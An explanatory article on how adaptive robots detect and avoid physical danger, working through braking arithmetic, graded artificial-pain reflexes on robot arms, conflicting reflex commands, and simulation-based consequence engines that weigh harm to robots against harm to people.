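# How adaptive robots notice danger, avoid it and learn from experience

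## What it means for a robot to regulate its own safety

Self-regulatory safety is a robot's use of its own measurements, predictions and memory to change its behaviour and avoid harm. A robot vacuum cleaner that backs away from the top of a staircase is a simple example. A four-legged robot that detects a slipping foot, shifts its weight and from then on walks more slowly on that kind of floor is a more advanced one, because it stores information from the slip and uses it later. The subject draws on control engineering and machine learning, and takes much of its vocabulary from the study of how animals protect themselves.

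### Once round the loop

Suppose a wheeled delivery robot carries parcels through an office building with walls, people and an open stairwell. It drives at 1 m/s, a slow walking pace, and can brake at 2 m/s². Braking from full speed takes v/a = 0.5 seconds and covers v²/2a = 0.25 m. If the sensors and computer need 0.2 seconds to respond, the robot travels another 0.2 m before braking starts, for a total of 0.45 m. If the designer sets the robot to react when the edge of the stairwell is 0.5 m away, it should stop 5 cm short, a small margin chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

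A robot regulates its own safety in a loop that starts with measurement. Laser scanners measure the distance to walls and legs, but a scan level with the floor passes over any hole in it, so detecting stairs going down requires another kind of sensor. Larsen, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic safe adaptation in unprecedented situations*, describe a wheeled base that has two laser scanners, as well as two depth cameras that are there partly to detect stairs. A robot also has to measure its own wheel speed, motor current, temperature and battery charge. Robohub's *Robot know thyself* (2012) calls a robot minimally self-aware, in a sense unrelated to sentience, if it reads its battery level and reacts when the level drops.

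Next the robot must judge the danger by turning the readings into a number or a category that can change what it does. For the stairwell, it only has to check whether the edge is closer than 0.5 m. Other dangers require several cues. *Risk-based Triggering of Bio-inspired Self-Preservation to Protect Robots from Threats* (Chiu, Araiza-Illan and Eder, 2017) simulates a delivery rover pursued by a drone. The rover computes a risk score from four equally weighted cues, which are the changes in the drone's distance, loudness and speed, and the rover's own battery level. As the score passes successive thresholds, the rover flees towards its destination, then flees in zigzags, then looks for shelter. In many configurations the drone stayed further from this rover than from one without the mechanism, and in some runs it never caught up.

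I would not copy that score for a stairwell.

No single cue can add more than 0.25 to the total score, but an edge 20 cm ahead should be enough on its own to signal danger. A second weakness is that Chiu and colleagues calculated both loudness and speed from the measured distance in their simulation, so an error in that measurement affects all three cues, which make up three quarters of the score.

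Engineers often describe this step with words normally used for animals. In this field, "pain" means a signal that a contact or load may do damage, and "fear" means a prediction that serious harm is likely soon. Neither word implies a feeling. In *Design and Human Evaluation of Tactile Withdrawal Reflexes*, Babayeva, Rustler and Hoffmann (2026) fitted a robot arm with pressure-sensitive skin. They call the detection of potentially damaging contact "artificial nociception" and explicitly distinguish it from subjective pain.

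The robot can then brake at the edge. This is a reflex, meaning a fast, preset reaction that interrupts or modifies the current task. The robot can also respond more slowly, for example by taking another corridor or calling a person. Driving at half speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter, about 6 cm.

The last step is to remember the outcome. Say the robot reacts at 0.5 m as planned but stops 2 cm from the edge instead of 5 cm. This is a near miss, an event that came close to causing harm but did not. Braking took 28 cm, so the real deceleration was about 1.8 m/s². If the robot remembers that figure, it can react at 0.53 m next time and restore its 5 cm margin. The figure may be wrong, though, because a 3 cm error in the depth camera would look the same to the robot.

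Software engineers use a similar loop, with the steps monitor, analyse, plan and execute arranged around a shared store of knowledge. Larsen and colleagues want to add a step between planning and execution in which the system tests a new plan, for instance in simulation. Their paper sets out the plans of RoboSAPIENS, a European project that began in January 2024, so it has no results yet. They acknowledge that if the sensors supply wrong information, the robot's picture of its situation will also be wrong, and that the proposed safeguards do not solve this problem.

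### Policies, rewards and a wet floor

A policy is the rule that turns what a robot observes into actions. An engineer can write one by hand ("if the edge is within 0.5 m, brake"), but in much of the work on learning robots, the policy is a neural network whose behavior comes from training rather than hand-written rules.

Reinforcement learning is one way to train a robot's policy. The robot, or a simulated copy of it, tries actions and receives a number called the reward after each step. The training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over the long run. The designer has to choose the reward, which defines what counts as doing well.

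Online adaptation means changing the controller while the robot is in operation. Bertoni (2026), in *Instinct and reflex inspired safety mechanisms for adaptive robots*, a master's thesis from the University of Bologna, gives two examples: switching between ready-made behaviours, and tuning the parameters of a neural network as the robot works. Bertoni's own experiment takes the second route. A small simulated robot with two driven wheels works in successive periods. In every second period the software makes random changes to the weights of the best network found so far, and if the changed network performs better, it becomes the new best. The measure of performance, which plays the part of a reward here, is

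Φ = V (1 − √Δv) (1 − i)

V is the average wheel speed from 0 to 1, with reverse counted as zero. Δv is the difference between the two wheels' speeds, and i is the strongest reading from the proximity sensors that detect obstacles, also from 0 to 1. So a robot scores highest when it drives fast and straight with nothing near it.

The formula has no term for holes, so under it the delivery robot would earn full marks while driving straight at the stairwell, until its front wheels left the floor. Bertoni's robot has a separate, fixed reflex that pushes it back from edges. The software computes the score after the reflex has changed the wheel speeds, so a robot that the reflex has stopped or reversed earns nothing for that step. The robot therefore loses points at edges, but only because someone built in the reflex first.

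Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a learned component was trained on and those it now meets. Suppose the delivery robot learned to brake on dry floors, but a cleaner has just mopped the landing and the robot can now brake at only 1 m/s². Stopping now takes 0.7 m, made up of 0.2 m travelled during the delay and 0.5 m of braking. The robot's policy has not changed, so it still reacts at 0.5 m, which is 0.2 m too late. As Bertoni points out, the common practice of optimising a controller before deploying it assumes that the surroundings will stay stable or that the robot can cope if they change.

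### People, the robot and the parcel

"Safe" can mean that a robot doesn't hurt people, that it doesn't damage itself, or that it completes its task, such as delivering a parcel. Treating these as the same thing causes much confusion. A failed delivery is a nuisance, but in most cases it isn't a safety matter. A robot can also protect itself while harming a person, or the reverse. It may roll over someone's foot without getting a scratch, or scrape along an empty corridor wall and harm only its own paint and the wall's. A robot that never leaves its charging dock protects everyone, including itself, but does no useful work.

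Chiu and colleagues observe that research on robot safety, like safety standards, has mostly focused on protecting people, although the robot and its load are also valuable property. Their list of possible responses to a threat includes some that protect the robot but interfere with its task. The rover might release its parcel to distract a thief and escape, abandoning the delivery and the customer's property. It might also shut down for a while if children pester it, which would delay the parcel.

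Sometimes protecting the robot protects people too. The 5 cm margin that keeps the delivery robot from falling down the stairs and wrecking itself also keeps it from landing on anyone walking up them.

A robot can endanger people by protecting itself. Suppose a wheel motor starts to overheat while the robot is crossing in front of an emergency exit. To spare the motor, the robot should stop at once and stay put, but if the fire alarm is ringing, it could block people's escape. Larsen and colleagues list exits blocked by stopped or malfunctioning robots among the situations that a fleet on a factory floor would have to handle. Stopping is a good default for avoiding collisions, but a robot that monitors only its own body cannot tell when stopping would be harmful.

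A single reward makes these conflicts easy to overlook. Suppose the designer gives the delivery robot 10 points per parcel and takes away 100 for hitting a person. A policy that delivers eleven parcels and then knocks somebody over scores 10 points, while a policy that stays in the dock scores none. Nobody intended ten parcels to make up for hitting a person, but that follows from the numbers. A larger penalty only raises the number of parcels required, which is a reason to keep harm to people out of the reward and treat it as a limit.

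### Changing surroundings, and the risk of trying things

Safety by construction is secured before operation through physical design, fixed protective functions or a controller proved to obey stated limits. For the delivery robot, that could mean a light, rounded shell, motors that cannot exceed 1 m/s, and a bumper switch that cuts the power regardless of the software. The skin that Babayeva and colleagues used normally works this way in industry, where any collision it detects stops the robot. Such measures have the great advantage of not depending on anything the robot has learned, but they depend on the conditions their designers assumed, such as a certain load, a certain grip or a closed gate across the stairs. They can also be too blunt. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025), a survey, starts from robots in unstructured and changing environments, where physical interaction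 is inevitable, and a robot that has to push doors open cannot stop at every touch. Designers therefore want the robot to use what it measures during operation. The two approaches overlap. *Model-Based AI planning and Execution Systems for Robotics* (2025) proposes a background monitor that enforces constraints at all times, such as a speed limit near people, and can switch the robot to a less aggressive skill. The limit is fixed in advance, but applying it requires measuring where people are as the robot works.

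A robot that is allowed to change its behaviour has to try things it has not done before, and it is most at risk when it does, partly because most random changes make a working controller worse. Bertoni expects collisions to be most likely at the start of adaptation and during exploratory periods, when the robot may be running a bad network. In a laboratory a person can catch the robot, but a robot alone in a building at night has no such help, and one bad fall can end its working life before it learns anything from the fall.

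The other part concerns the robot's judgement of danger, which it learned from its own past behaviour. If the delivery robot has always approached the landing at 1 m/s, it has no data on taking the corner at 1.5 m/s or reversing round it. When the robot changes its behaviour, it causes a distribution shift. It enters situations for which it has no data, so its warnings are least reliable when it needs them most.

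One remedy is to experiment only where it is safe to do so. In one of the RoboSAPIENS case studies, a ship has to sail a zigzag course to gather data about how it handles, and Larsen and colleagues allow this only with enough clearance from nearby objects and structures. The delivery robot could likewise test its brakes on a wet floor in an empty hall, away from the stairs. Another remedy is a second controller that takes over when an experiment goes wrong. *SafeExplorer* (2026) uses such a controller and reduces falls during training, though so far only in simulation. The method still needs a hand-designed safe region, and its recovery controller can fail, so emergency stops and human supervision remain necessary.

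In Bertoni's experiments, also in simulation, exploration revealed a gap in a robot's safety reflexes. The robot had ground sensors only at the front, so its edge reflex worked when it drove forwards, but it fell when it backed towards an edge. Bertoni added ground sensors at the back, but the robot still sometimes fell because the sensors detected an edge only when it was almost on it. The thesis gives no count of these falls. The delivery robot would have the same problem with such sensors, because it needs 25 cm to brake from 1 m/s and a ground sensor mounted 10 cm ahead of the wheels gives it only 10 cm.

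## Reflexes and artificial pain

A robot can brake at the top of a staircase using one sensor reading and one threshold, but touch is harder to judge. A robot arm that works beside people will brush against sleeves, lean on the table it is wiping, and sometimes get stuck against a bench. It can't stop at every contact, but if it ignores gentle ones, it may also ignore the first moments of a crushing one. Researchers who build artificial pain into robots therefore often grade the contact first, then choose a response to match.

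### From a dent to a pain class

Kuehn and Haddadin (2016), in *An Artificial Robot Nervous System To Teach Robots How To Feel Pain*, describe an unusually complete scheme of this kind, meant mainly to protect the robot. Ackerman reports in *Researchers Teaching Robots to Feel and React to Pain* (2016) that Kuehn also expects it to protect people, because unnoticed damage can cause accidents. That is plausible, but Kuehn and Haddadin's experiments don't test it.

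The scheme starts with a simulated skin 2 cm thick, with layers of 2, 4 and 14 mm that roughly follow the proportions of human skin. It contains about ten artificial neurons per cubic centimetre, slightly more in the deeper layers. A neuron stays idle until something presses on the tissue around it. Then it fires for a fixed time, rests for a fixed time, and fires again if the pressure is still there. Every pulse, or spike, is the same size, so the number of active neurons, rather than the signal from any single one, indicates how hard the contact is.

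When a round object of radius R sinks to a depth δ in the top layer, the model counts the neurons in a cylinder around the dent:

N = ρ · πδ(2Rδ − δ²)

Here ρ is the number of neurons per unit volume. With R = 10 cm, the value in Kuehn and Haddadin's simulations, a 1 mm dent reaches about 6 neurons and a 2 mm dent about 25, so doubling the depth roughly quadruples the count.

The controller uses four signals. Depth is the count itself, and speed is how fast the count changes. For stress, the count extends to about twice the depth of the dent because pressure spreads into the tissue below, so the 1 mm dent has a stress signal of about 25, compared with a depth signal of 6. The repetition signal grows while an object pushes in and fades once the object withdraws, so repeated knocks can add up even if each one is minor.

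What these signals change is the behaviour of an impedance controller, which makes the arm act as if springs held its joints at a target position:

torque = K(q_d − q) + τ_ff + damping + gravity compensation

In this formula, q is the actual joint position, q_d is the target and K is the stiffness of the imaginary spring. τ_ff is a feedforward torque, an extra push that the controller adds without waiting for the arm to drift off target. Stress moves the target away from the contact, repetition raises the stiffness, and depth and speed set the extra push.

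In the simulations, the robot slides along a line and holds its position with a stiffness of 5,000 N/m, so moving the target back by 2 cm immediately pulls the robot back with 100 N, roughly the weight of a 10 kg load. The extra push can add up to another 100 N, with up to 50 N each from depth and speed. If both signals are at half their maximum, the push adds 50 N in total. Stiffness can rise only to 5,500 N/m.

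The robot also uses the stress signal to sort each contact into one of four pain classes. With no pain, it treats the contact as a disturbance, compensates for it and continues its task. Light pain makes it retreat smoothly and return when the contact ends. With moderate pain, it retreats faster and further, and takes longer to return. Severe pain makes it abandon the task. The motors then only support the arm's weight and damp its movement, so anyone can push the arm aside. The robot stays in this state until a person intervenes.

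In the worst class of pain, the robot goes passive instead of pulling away. Kuehn and Haddadin reason that it may already be damaged, and moving could make the damage worse. Going passive also makes sense for an arm caught between two heavy objects. It makes less sense if the arm has pinned somebody to a table, because the arm will yield to a push but won't lift itself off.

Simulations of a 4.5 kg robot colliding with a 4.5 kg object at 0.5 m/s showed how each controller setting changed the size of the reaction and the recovery time. The physical tests used a KUKA LWR4+, a seven-joint arm, with a BioTac sensor as its fingertip. A person pressed the fingertip with a finger, at different strengths and several times in a row, and the arm showed its reactions to light, moderate and severe pain. The arm also touched a plastic cup of freshly boiled water. Every joint then moved by 5 degrees, and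 the arm waited 4 seconds before returning.

These tests did not use the three-layer tissue. The sensor's pressure reading replaced the stress count, a simple counter replaced the repetition signal, and temperature was added. Depth and speed had no equivalent on the arm, so the evidence for them comes only from simulation. Kuehn and Haddadin also assume that the controller knows the direction of the contact, which is a mild assumption for one fingertip but a much bigger one for a whole arm. They showed that graded reactions can run on real hardware, but they didn't compare the arm with one that simply stops, or measure whether the reactions reduced damage.

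### Three ways to pull back

Babayeva and colleagues had touch sensing over a whole arm. Ten air-filled pads cover their UR10e, a six-joint industrial arm, and each pad has one pressure sensor. The software turns the rise in pressure, p, into a gain G between 0 (stay put) and 1 (withdraw fully):

- below 6 hPa, G = 0
- from 6 to 12 hPa, G = 0.35 · s((p − 6)/6)
- from 12 to 20 hPa, G = 0.35 + 0.65 · s((p − 12)/8)
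- from 20 hPa upwards, G = 1

A hectopascal (hPa) is about the pressure under one centimetre of water. The function s is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through 0.5 at its midpoint. A pressure of 9 hPa lies halfway through the second range, so the gain is G = 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.175. At 16 hPa, halfway through the third range, G = 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.5 = 0.675. The gain therefore almost quadruples between these two points, while the pressure slightly less than doubles.

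The figure of 0.35 comes from an earlier experiment on human withdrawal reflexes, in which a strong painful stimulus bent the elbow by about 6.5 degrees and a weaker one by about 2.3 degrees, or 35% as much. Babayeva and colleagues chose the pressure limits through preliminary trials rather than from human data, and say they are specific to their robot and skin.

They then compared three rules for turning a touch into a movement. The uniform reflex ignores G once the pressure has passed 6 hPa and always adds the same angles to the first four joints, folding the arm roughly towards its base. The location-dependent reflex imitates human withdrawal. It multiplies each joint's maximum movement by G and by a weight that depends on which part of the arm somebody touched. For a touch on the forearm, the formulas give these movements, provided that no joint reaches its limit:

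| Joint | Uniform reflex, any touch above 6 hPa | Location-dependent, 9 hPa | Location-dependent, 16 hPa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 20° | 0° | 0° |
| Shoulder | 35° | 7° | 38° |
| Elbow | 73° | 20° | 99° |
| Wrist | 36.5° | 3° | 20° |

Under the location-dependent rule, two almost identical touches can produce visibly different reactions. The gain G rises continuously through 12 hPa, but the weights switch to another set there, so the elbow movement for a forearm touch jumps from about 41 to 51 degrees.

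The third reflex, the Cartesian reflex, works in ordinary space instead of joint angles. It calculates the joint movements needed to pull the touched pad back from the contact, perpendicular to the pad's surface, for half a second at a speed proportional to G. After any of the three reflexes, the arm returns to where it was and resumes its task.

Fifteen people tried all three reflexes, in varied order. The arm traced a figure of eight while pads turned red one at a time, and participants touched each red pad with one finger, at least ten times per reflex. When asked afterwards which reflex felt safest, participants gave the uniform reflex seven more votes than the runner-up. It also led on "most natural" by only two votes and on "most human-like" by only one. The Cartesian reflex won "most appropriate" by one vote. The three reflexes scored almost the same on a standard questionnaire scale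 for perceived safety, so even the preference for the uniform reflex on safety depends on how people are asked.

Babayeva and colleagues think that people liked the uniform reflex because they could predict it after a few touches. That seems a reasonable reading of the comments, but the study needs repeating because it had only 15 participants, most of whom had never worked with a robot arm. It measured how the reflexes felt, not contact forces, bruises or wear on the arm, and nobody got trapped. A reflex can feel safe without being safe. Folding towards the base, for example, sometimes moves the touched pad towards the finger instead of away from it. The Cartesian reflex avoids this, but people found it abrupt.

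A reflex that pulls the arm away from a contact can also move it into someone. Participants complained that in some postures the location-dependent reflex withdrew one part of the arm while another part came towards them. The risk is greater with two people. If the arm is extended 1 m, a base turn of 20 degrees sweeps its tip about 35 cm sideways, enough to hit a colleague standing 30 cm away on the far side. The Cartesian reflex has the same problem, since it moves directly away from the first person even if someone else is standing there. The software can adjust a reflex when it detects a new contact, but by then the arm has already hit the second person.

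To do better, the robot has to detect what is behind it before it withdraws. Babayeva and colleagues mention a humanoid controller that combines touch, proximity sensing and vision to treat people as constraints on movement. A slower or shorter reflex would also reduce the harm from a mistaken withdrawal, but it would leave the first person in contact with the robot for longer.

### Skins that trigger the reflex themselves

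In the studies above, sensors send their readings to a controller, which determines the robot's response. Several groups have moved part of this processing into the robot's skin. City University of Hong Kong's *Prof. YU Xinge's Research Team Develops Neuromorphic Robotic e-skin* (2025) describes an electronic skin in which intense or persistent pressure triggers a protective movement without central processing. According to the technology site TechSpot, the skin encodes pressure mainly in the frequency of its pulses, and a preset threshold separates ordinary touch from pain. In a test, a robot arm fitted with the skin recoiled from excessive pressure.

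A few years earlier, Electronics Online's *'Mini brains' help robots recognise pain* (2020) reported on a prototype from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore that spread small processors through the robot's skin, where they could also learn which stimuli do damage. Its developers claimed that this cut wiring and response time by a factor of five to ten. Heat can also trigger a reflex. In *High-Reliability Thermoreceptors with Minimal Temporal and Spatial Variations Through Photo-Induced Patterning Thermoelectrics* (2025), a temperature difference across a material generates a voltage, and if the amplified voltage is high enough, a robot arm carries out a preset movement.

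The "pain" thresholds in these devices mark the point where the reflex starts, which may not be close to the point where damage begins. *A Bioinspired Perceptual Sensor for Spatiotemporal Decoding of Haptic and Pain Stimuli* (2026), which is about prostheses, puts the onset of pain at a load of 12.80 kPa because the sensor's electrical response starts to change qualitatively at the corresponding current. The heat-sensing arm reacts at whatever voltage activates its control module. The 6 hPa limit on the skin-covered UR10e was set by trying out touches. None of these thresholds was found by loading a robot until something broke, so the point where damage begins is a separate question for each machine. The numbers also can't be compared with each other. The UR10e's pads measure a change in air pressure inside the pad, and the same push can give different readings depending on where it lands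 and how large an area it covers.

The main argument for making decisions locally is speed. *Near-sensor Computing for Rapid Visuotactile Perception* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a soft fingertip with a camera inside. When something presses on the fingertip, the camera films how the surface deforms, and a chip beside the camera calculates the depth of the dent. If the depth passes a threshold, the chip triggers the motor directly. In 50 trials with a pin, the finger started to move an average of 28.3 milliseconds after contact. A loop that sent the images to a PC took 169.9 milliseconds over 81 trials. Zhu and colleagues cite figures of 65 to 137 milliseconds for human withdrawal reflexes.

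If the finger and the pin were closing at 0.5 m/s, they would cover 1.4 cm in the shorter time and 8.5 cm in the longer one. The extra distance could easily be enough for the pin to puncture a soft fingertip instead of only denting it.

The faster calculation probably explains less of the sixfold gain than it appears to. The two loops used different touch sensors, and an ordinary desktop processor finished the depth calculation within 0.93 milliseconds in 99% of frames. Most of the 149 milliseconds that the PC loop needed before it issued a command must therefore have gone on other steps, such as capturing and transferring images. The fast loop is already close to the limit set by its motor, which accounts for 18.1 of the 28.3 milliseconds, a delay that better electronics can't remove. Both loops were timed only until the finger first moved, so the figures exclude the time it needs to get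 clear of the pin.

Babayeva and colleagues read their pads about 25 times a second, so up to 40 milliseconds can pass before the computer receives any sign of contact. An arm moving at 0.5 m/s travels 2 cm in that time. Participants rated the responsiveness well, and the delay may be acceptable when a cushioned arm touches a person's hand, but it would be slow if the arm touched a pin.

Fast reflexes don't help where a robot has no sensation or only coarse sensation. If each pad gives a single pressure value, the robot can tell which pad somebody touched but not where on the pad, and it can't distinguish one firm finger from two lighter ones. The Hong Kong skin locates contacts more finely, but Whalen, a science and technology writer for *The Debrief*, reports that several simultaneous contacts can confuse it. This is a problem for a robot in a crowd, or for one caught between two surfaces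 that press on it from both sides.

A broken sensor creates a blind spot that is harder to notice, because a lack of signal from damaged skin looks like a lack of touch. In the Hong Kong team's design, each sensor sends a pulse at regular intervals even when nothing touches it. This simple check seems to me the most useful feature of the design. If the pulses stop, the system marks that area as damaged or disconnected, and a technician can swap the patch, which magnets hold in place. The pulses show that a sensor can still send signals, but not that its readings are right.

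### When the reflex and the task disagree

A robot is usually carrying out a task when a reflex starts, so its designer has to decide what happens to the task command. The UR10e's software pauses the task until the reflex is over. For the small two-wheeled robot described earlier, Bertoni chose to add the commands together. Every behaviour, including the neural network's, produces a vector with a direction and a speed, and the software drives the wheels with the sum. The network keeps changing as the robot drives, but the reflexes involve no learning, so they work from the first second.

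The robot has five reflexes, which Bertoni tested only in simulation. Near a ledge, one reflex pushes the robot away at full speed. Near an obstacle, another pushes only half as hard, so the robot slows down but can still reach an object it has to pick up. The other three react to heat, steep slopes, and long periods at full speed that might overheat the motors. Bertoni reports that the robot survived longer in an arena with a hole when it had the ledge reflex.

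Addition makes it easy to attach reflexes to an existing controller, but the network's output can then weaken or cancel a reflex. Suppose +1 is full speed forwards and −1 is full speed backwards. If the network outputs +0.6 at a ledge, the reflex adds −1 and the robot backs away at 0.4 of full speed. If the network outputs +1, the sum is zero, so the robot gets a command to stop rather than back away, and its remaining speed may carry it over the ledge.

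Now put a wall close behind the robot. The obstacle reflex sees the wall with the rear sensors and pushes forwards with +0.5. The total becomes

1 − 1 + 0.5 = +0.5

and the robot drives off the ledge at half speed. Both reflexes did what they were designed to do. The task command and the lesser danger simply outvoted the greater one.

Bertoni suggests preventing the falls that happened because the ground sensors detected ledges too late by making the push stronger, so that the ledge reflex prevails, or longer. Doubling the push to −2 would change the sum above to −0.5 and send the robot back towards the wall, and hitting the wall is clearly better than falling. But someone would then have to decide which danger is worse, and by how much, for every pair of dangers, and adding vectors was appealing partly because it needs no such ranking.

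Pausing the task, as on the UR10e, stops it from influencing the robot's movement during a reflex. But then nothing corrects a reflex that moves the robot the wrong way, as Bertoni's heat and slope reflexes sometimes do. The robot's thermometer measures heat but not where it comes from, so the heat reflex pushes the robot backwards on the assumption that it drove in forwards. A robot that reversed into the hot area would be pushed further in. The slope reflex has a similar problem because the accelerometer alone can't show which way the robot is facing relative to the slope. The ledge and obstacle reflexes did best because separate sensors at the front and back show which side the danger is on. A reflex needs information about the direction of a threat as well as its size, as Kuehn and Haddadin also had to assume.

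### Reacting before contact

Bertoni's obstacle reflex acts before anything touches the robot. Chiu and colleagues went further with a delivery rover that flees, zigzags or hides from a drone as its risk score rises. They generated 150 sets of starting positions and tested three versions of the rover on each, against both a drone that never stopped chasing and one that turned back to save its battery.

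| Out of 150 runs | No self-protection | Fleeing only | Fleeing, zigzagging and hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent drone: parcel delivered | 138 | 138 | 116 |
| Persistent drone: rover captured | 11 | 12 | 32 |
| Drone that gives up: parcel delivered | 145 | 145 | 143 |
| Drone that gives up: rover captured | 5 | 2 | 6 |

The rover with the full set of defences did worst. The persistent drone caught it nearly three times as often as a rover that ignored the drone. Fleeing alone made almost no difference to how often the rover was caught, although it usually left the rover further from the drone at the end. The rover gained this distance because it fled at 1 m/s while the drone flew at 0.5 m/s. The simulator also made the task easier by supplying the drone's exact position, so the rover never had to cope with a false alarm or a drone it failed to notice.

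One of the two problems Chiu and colleagues saw was that the rover sometimes switched back and forth between goals. When it headed for shelter, its risk score fell, so it turned back towards the delivery point. The score then rose again, and meanwhile the drone caught up. Kuehn and Haddadin's controller has a rule against this kind of switching. It can't move from a higher pain class to a lower one until the arm has fully recovered. A similar rule might have helped the rover keep to one destination, though nobody has tried it there.

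The other problem was that the route to shelter sometimes led towards the drone. The hiding place was fixed, and the score that sent the rover there measured only the current danger, not where the rover and the drone would be five seconds later. Chiu and colleagues suggest adding a prediction of the drone's movements, which would let the rover compare routes before it sets off.

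## Predicting the consequences of an action

The rover that drove towards the drone on its way to shelter needed a way to test its route before taking it. A robot can do this with an internal model, which is a simulation or learned predictor of its body and surroundings. The robot tries the action in the model first, because simulating a fall uses computing time but doesn't damage the robot.

### Testing actions in a simulator

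Winfield (2014), in *Robots with Internal Models*, describes a design that he calls a consequence engine. It works in a cycle:

1. A tracking system measures the positions of the robot, the obstacles and any people nearby, and how fast they are moving. The engine sets up its simulator to match.
2. The robot's controller lists the actions it could take next.
3. The simulator runs one of these actions for a fixed time. It uses a copy of the robot's own controller, so the simulated robot should react as the real one would. The simulator then returns to the starting state and runs the next action.
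4. The engine scores each outcome for safety.
5. It passes the safe actions to the controller, which picks the one that best serves the task.

Winfield's example is a robot with a wall to its left and a deep hole straight ahead.

| Action | Distance moved | Predicted outcome | Passed to the controller? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 5 cm | Hits the wall | No |
| Straight ahead | 10 cm | Falls into the hole | No |
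| Ahead right | 20 cm | No collision | Yes |
| Stand still | 0 cm | No collision | Yes |

The controller chooses "ahead right" because it brings the robot closer to its destination. The robot avoids the hole without ever having fallen into one. Winfield borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between "Skinnerian" creatures, which learn by physically trying actions, and "Popperian" ones, which discard bad actions before trying them.

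A consequence engine would also help in the previous section's example of the ledge and the wall, where two reflexes and a task command combined to produce an order to drive off the ledge. The engine would simulate the drive, predict a fall and remove that order from its list of possible actions, leaving the option of standing still. This would work only if the simulator included the ledge.

Sometimes every action is dangerous. Winfield's solution is to replace the yes-or-no judgment of safety with a danger score, such as 0 for safe, 4 for a low-speed collision and 10 for a fatal outcome, and to forward the least dangerous action.

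Winfield argues that adding the engine can't make a robot less safe, because it only removes options. If the engine wrongly rejects a safe action, the robot is more cautious than it needs to be. If it wrongly accepts a dangerous one, the robot would have done the same thing without it. This argument covers each mistake separately, but the two together can do harm. Suppose the robot in the table is about to go right, which is safe, and the simulator wrongly predicts a collision there. The robot stands still instead, and a trolley that its sensors missed hits it from behind. Without the engine, it would have moved out of the way. Such combinations may be rare, but how often they occur has to be measured.

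### A corridor with five other robots

In *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots*, Blum, Winfield and Hafner (2018) tested the engine in a corridor 2.2 m long and 1 m wide. They used six e-pucks, small wheeled robots with a top speed of about 0.1 m/s. One had to travel 2 m to the far end. The other five started in random positions, drove straight ahead and turned away from obstacles at the last moment.

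The robot with the engine tried to keep every other robot at least 22 cm away. It chose which point on a grid to drive to, and each point had a score for progress towards the goal. If the simulation predicted that another robot would come too close, the engine subtracted about 100 times the highest progress score. Progress could never make up for that, so this robot couldn't accept more danger for better performance the way the delivery robot with ten points per parcel could.

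For comparison, the same robot also drove straight for the goal from the same starting positions, using only its infrared sensors to avoid collisions. Blum and colleagues ran each version 54 times with physical robots and 88 times entirely in simulation. The averages below include the danger ratio, which is the share of the run during which another robot was too close.

| | Physical, no engine | Physical, with engine | Simulated, no engine | Simulated, with engine |
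|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger ratio | 25.2% | 2.0% | 22.3% | 0.35% |
| Distance travelled | 1.93 m | 2.65 m | 1.93 m | 2.45 m |
| Time taken | 19.6 s | 31.6 s | 25.3 s | 35.8 s |
| Internal simulations per time step | 0 | 9.1 | 0 | 8.6 |

Blum and colleagues found that the method added about 50% to the time taken and 30% to the distance travelled. For the physical robots alone, the increases were 61% and 37%. In a later review, *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, Winfield (2018) writes that the chance of another robot coming too close fell to zero. That is nearly true of the simulated runs, but the physical robot still spent about 2% of its time too close to another.

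The simulated robot had an advantage because the same simulator produced both the events and the predictions. Blum and colleagues also discarded the 10 to 20% of simulated runs in which a robot got stuck on a wall or another robot, which never happened with the physical robots.

These results probably overstate the benefit of prediction itself. The robot without the engine detected its neighbours only within a few centimetres, so it couldn't keep them 22 cm away. The robot with the engine received its own position and its neighbours' from an external motion-capture camera system. Some of the improvement may come from this better information rather than from prediction. A fairer comparison would use a robot that receives the same positions and simply steers away from the closest neighbour, but the experiment didn't include one. The experiment also measured distance rather than injury, and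 the robot without the engine did avoid collisions.

### Whose harm counts

In the corridor, the engine scored each action by the distance between its own robot and the others. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) added a separate danger score for a person. In its example, a robot and a person are heading for a hole, and the person will fall in unless something stops her.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Prediction |
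|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Robot is safe, person falls |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot and person collide at low speed |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot is safe, person falls |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the engine forwards the actions that are safe for the robot. Otherwise, it forwards the action that is least dangerous for the person. Here it selects "ahead right", which raises the robot's danger from 0 to 4 to reduce the person's from 10 to 4.

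Winfield and colleagues tested the idea with e-puck robots, one of which acted as a proxy for the person. The hole was a virtual 60 cm square. On its own, the robot with the engine always drove round the hole. When the proxy headed for the hole, the robot left its route, moved into the proxy's path and diverted it every time. The two rarely collided, because the proxy's own obstacle avoidance made it turn away. A person might instead step round the robot and continue towards the hole.

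They then added a second proxy human. Both proxies headed for the hole at the same time, from the same distance. Winfield reports 33 runs in Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014). The robot saved one proxy in 16 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14. In those 14 runs it had time to save one, but it reran its predictions every half second and would start towards one proxy, turn towards the other, and reach neither in time.

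The rover that switched between its destination and its shelter had a similar fault. A rule that made the robot finish one rescue before starting another would probably have saved at least one proxy in most of the failed runs, though Winfield and colleagues didn't test this. They deliberately left out any rule for choosing between the proxies because they considered the choice a matter for ethics rather than engineering.

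Even without the rule, the robot still makes a choice. With the e-pucks, small differences in starting position and timing often determined which proxy the robot saved. In a repeat with small humanoid NAO robots, Winfield notes that the robot also tended to favour the slower of the two proxies, an unintended side effect of how the software selected actions.

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, made the priorities explicit in their version by ranking people before robots and giving each outcome a severity number. For each action, the software adds up the severity of everything that would happen to people. It keeps the actions with the lowest total and only then considers what would happen to the robot.

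The robot's choice therefore depends on how the designer scores each harm. If a low-speed collision scores 4 and a fatal fall scores 10, bumping into three people scores 12, so the robot would let one person die instead. Raising the score for a death to 100 would solve that case, but 26 bumps would then outweigh a death. The designer could also rule out such trades by minimising deaths first and bumps second, but a simulator cannot determine which of these approaches is right.

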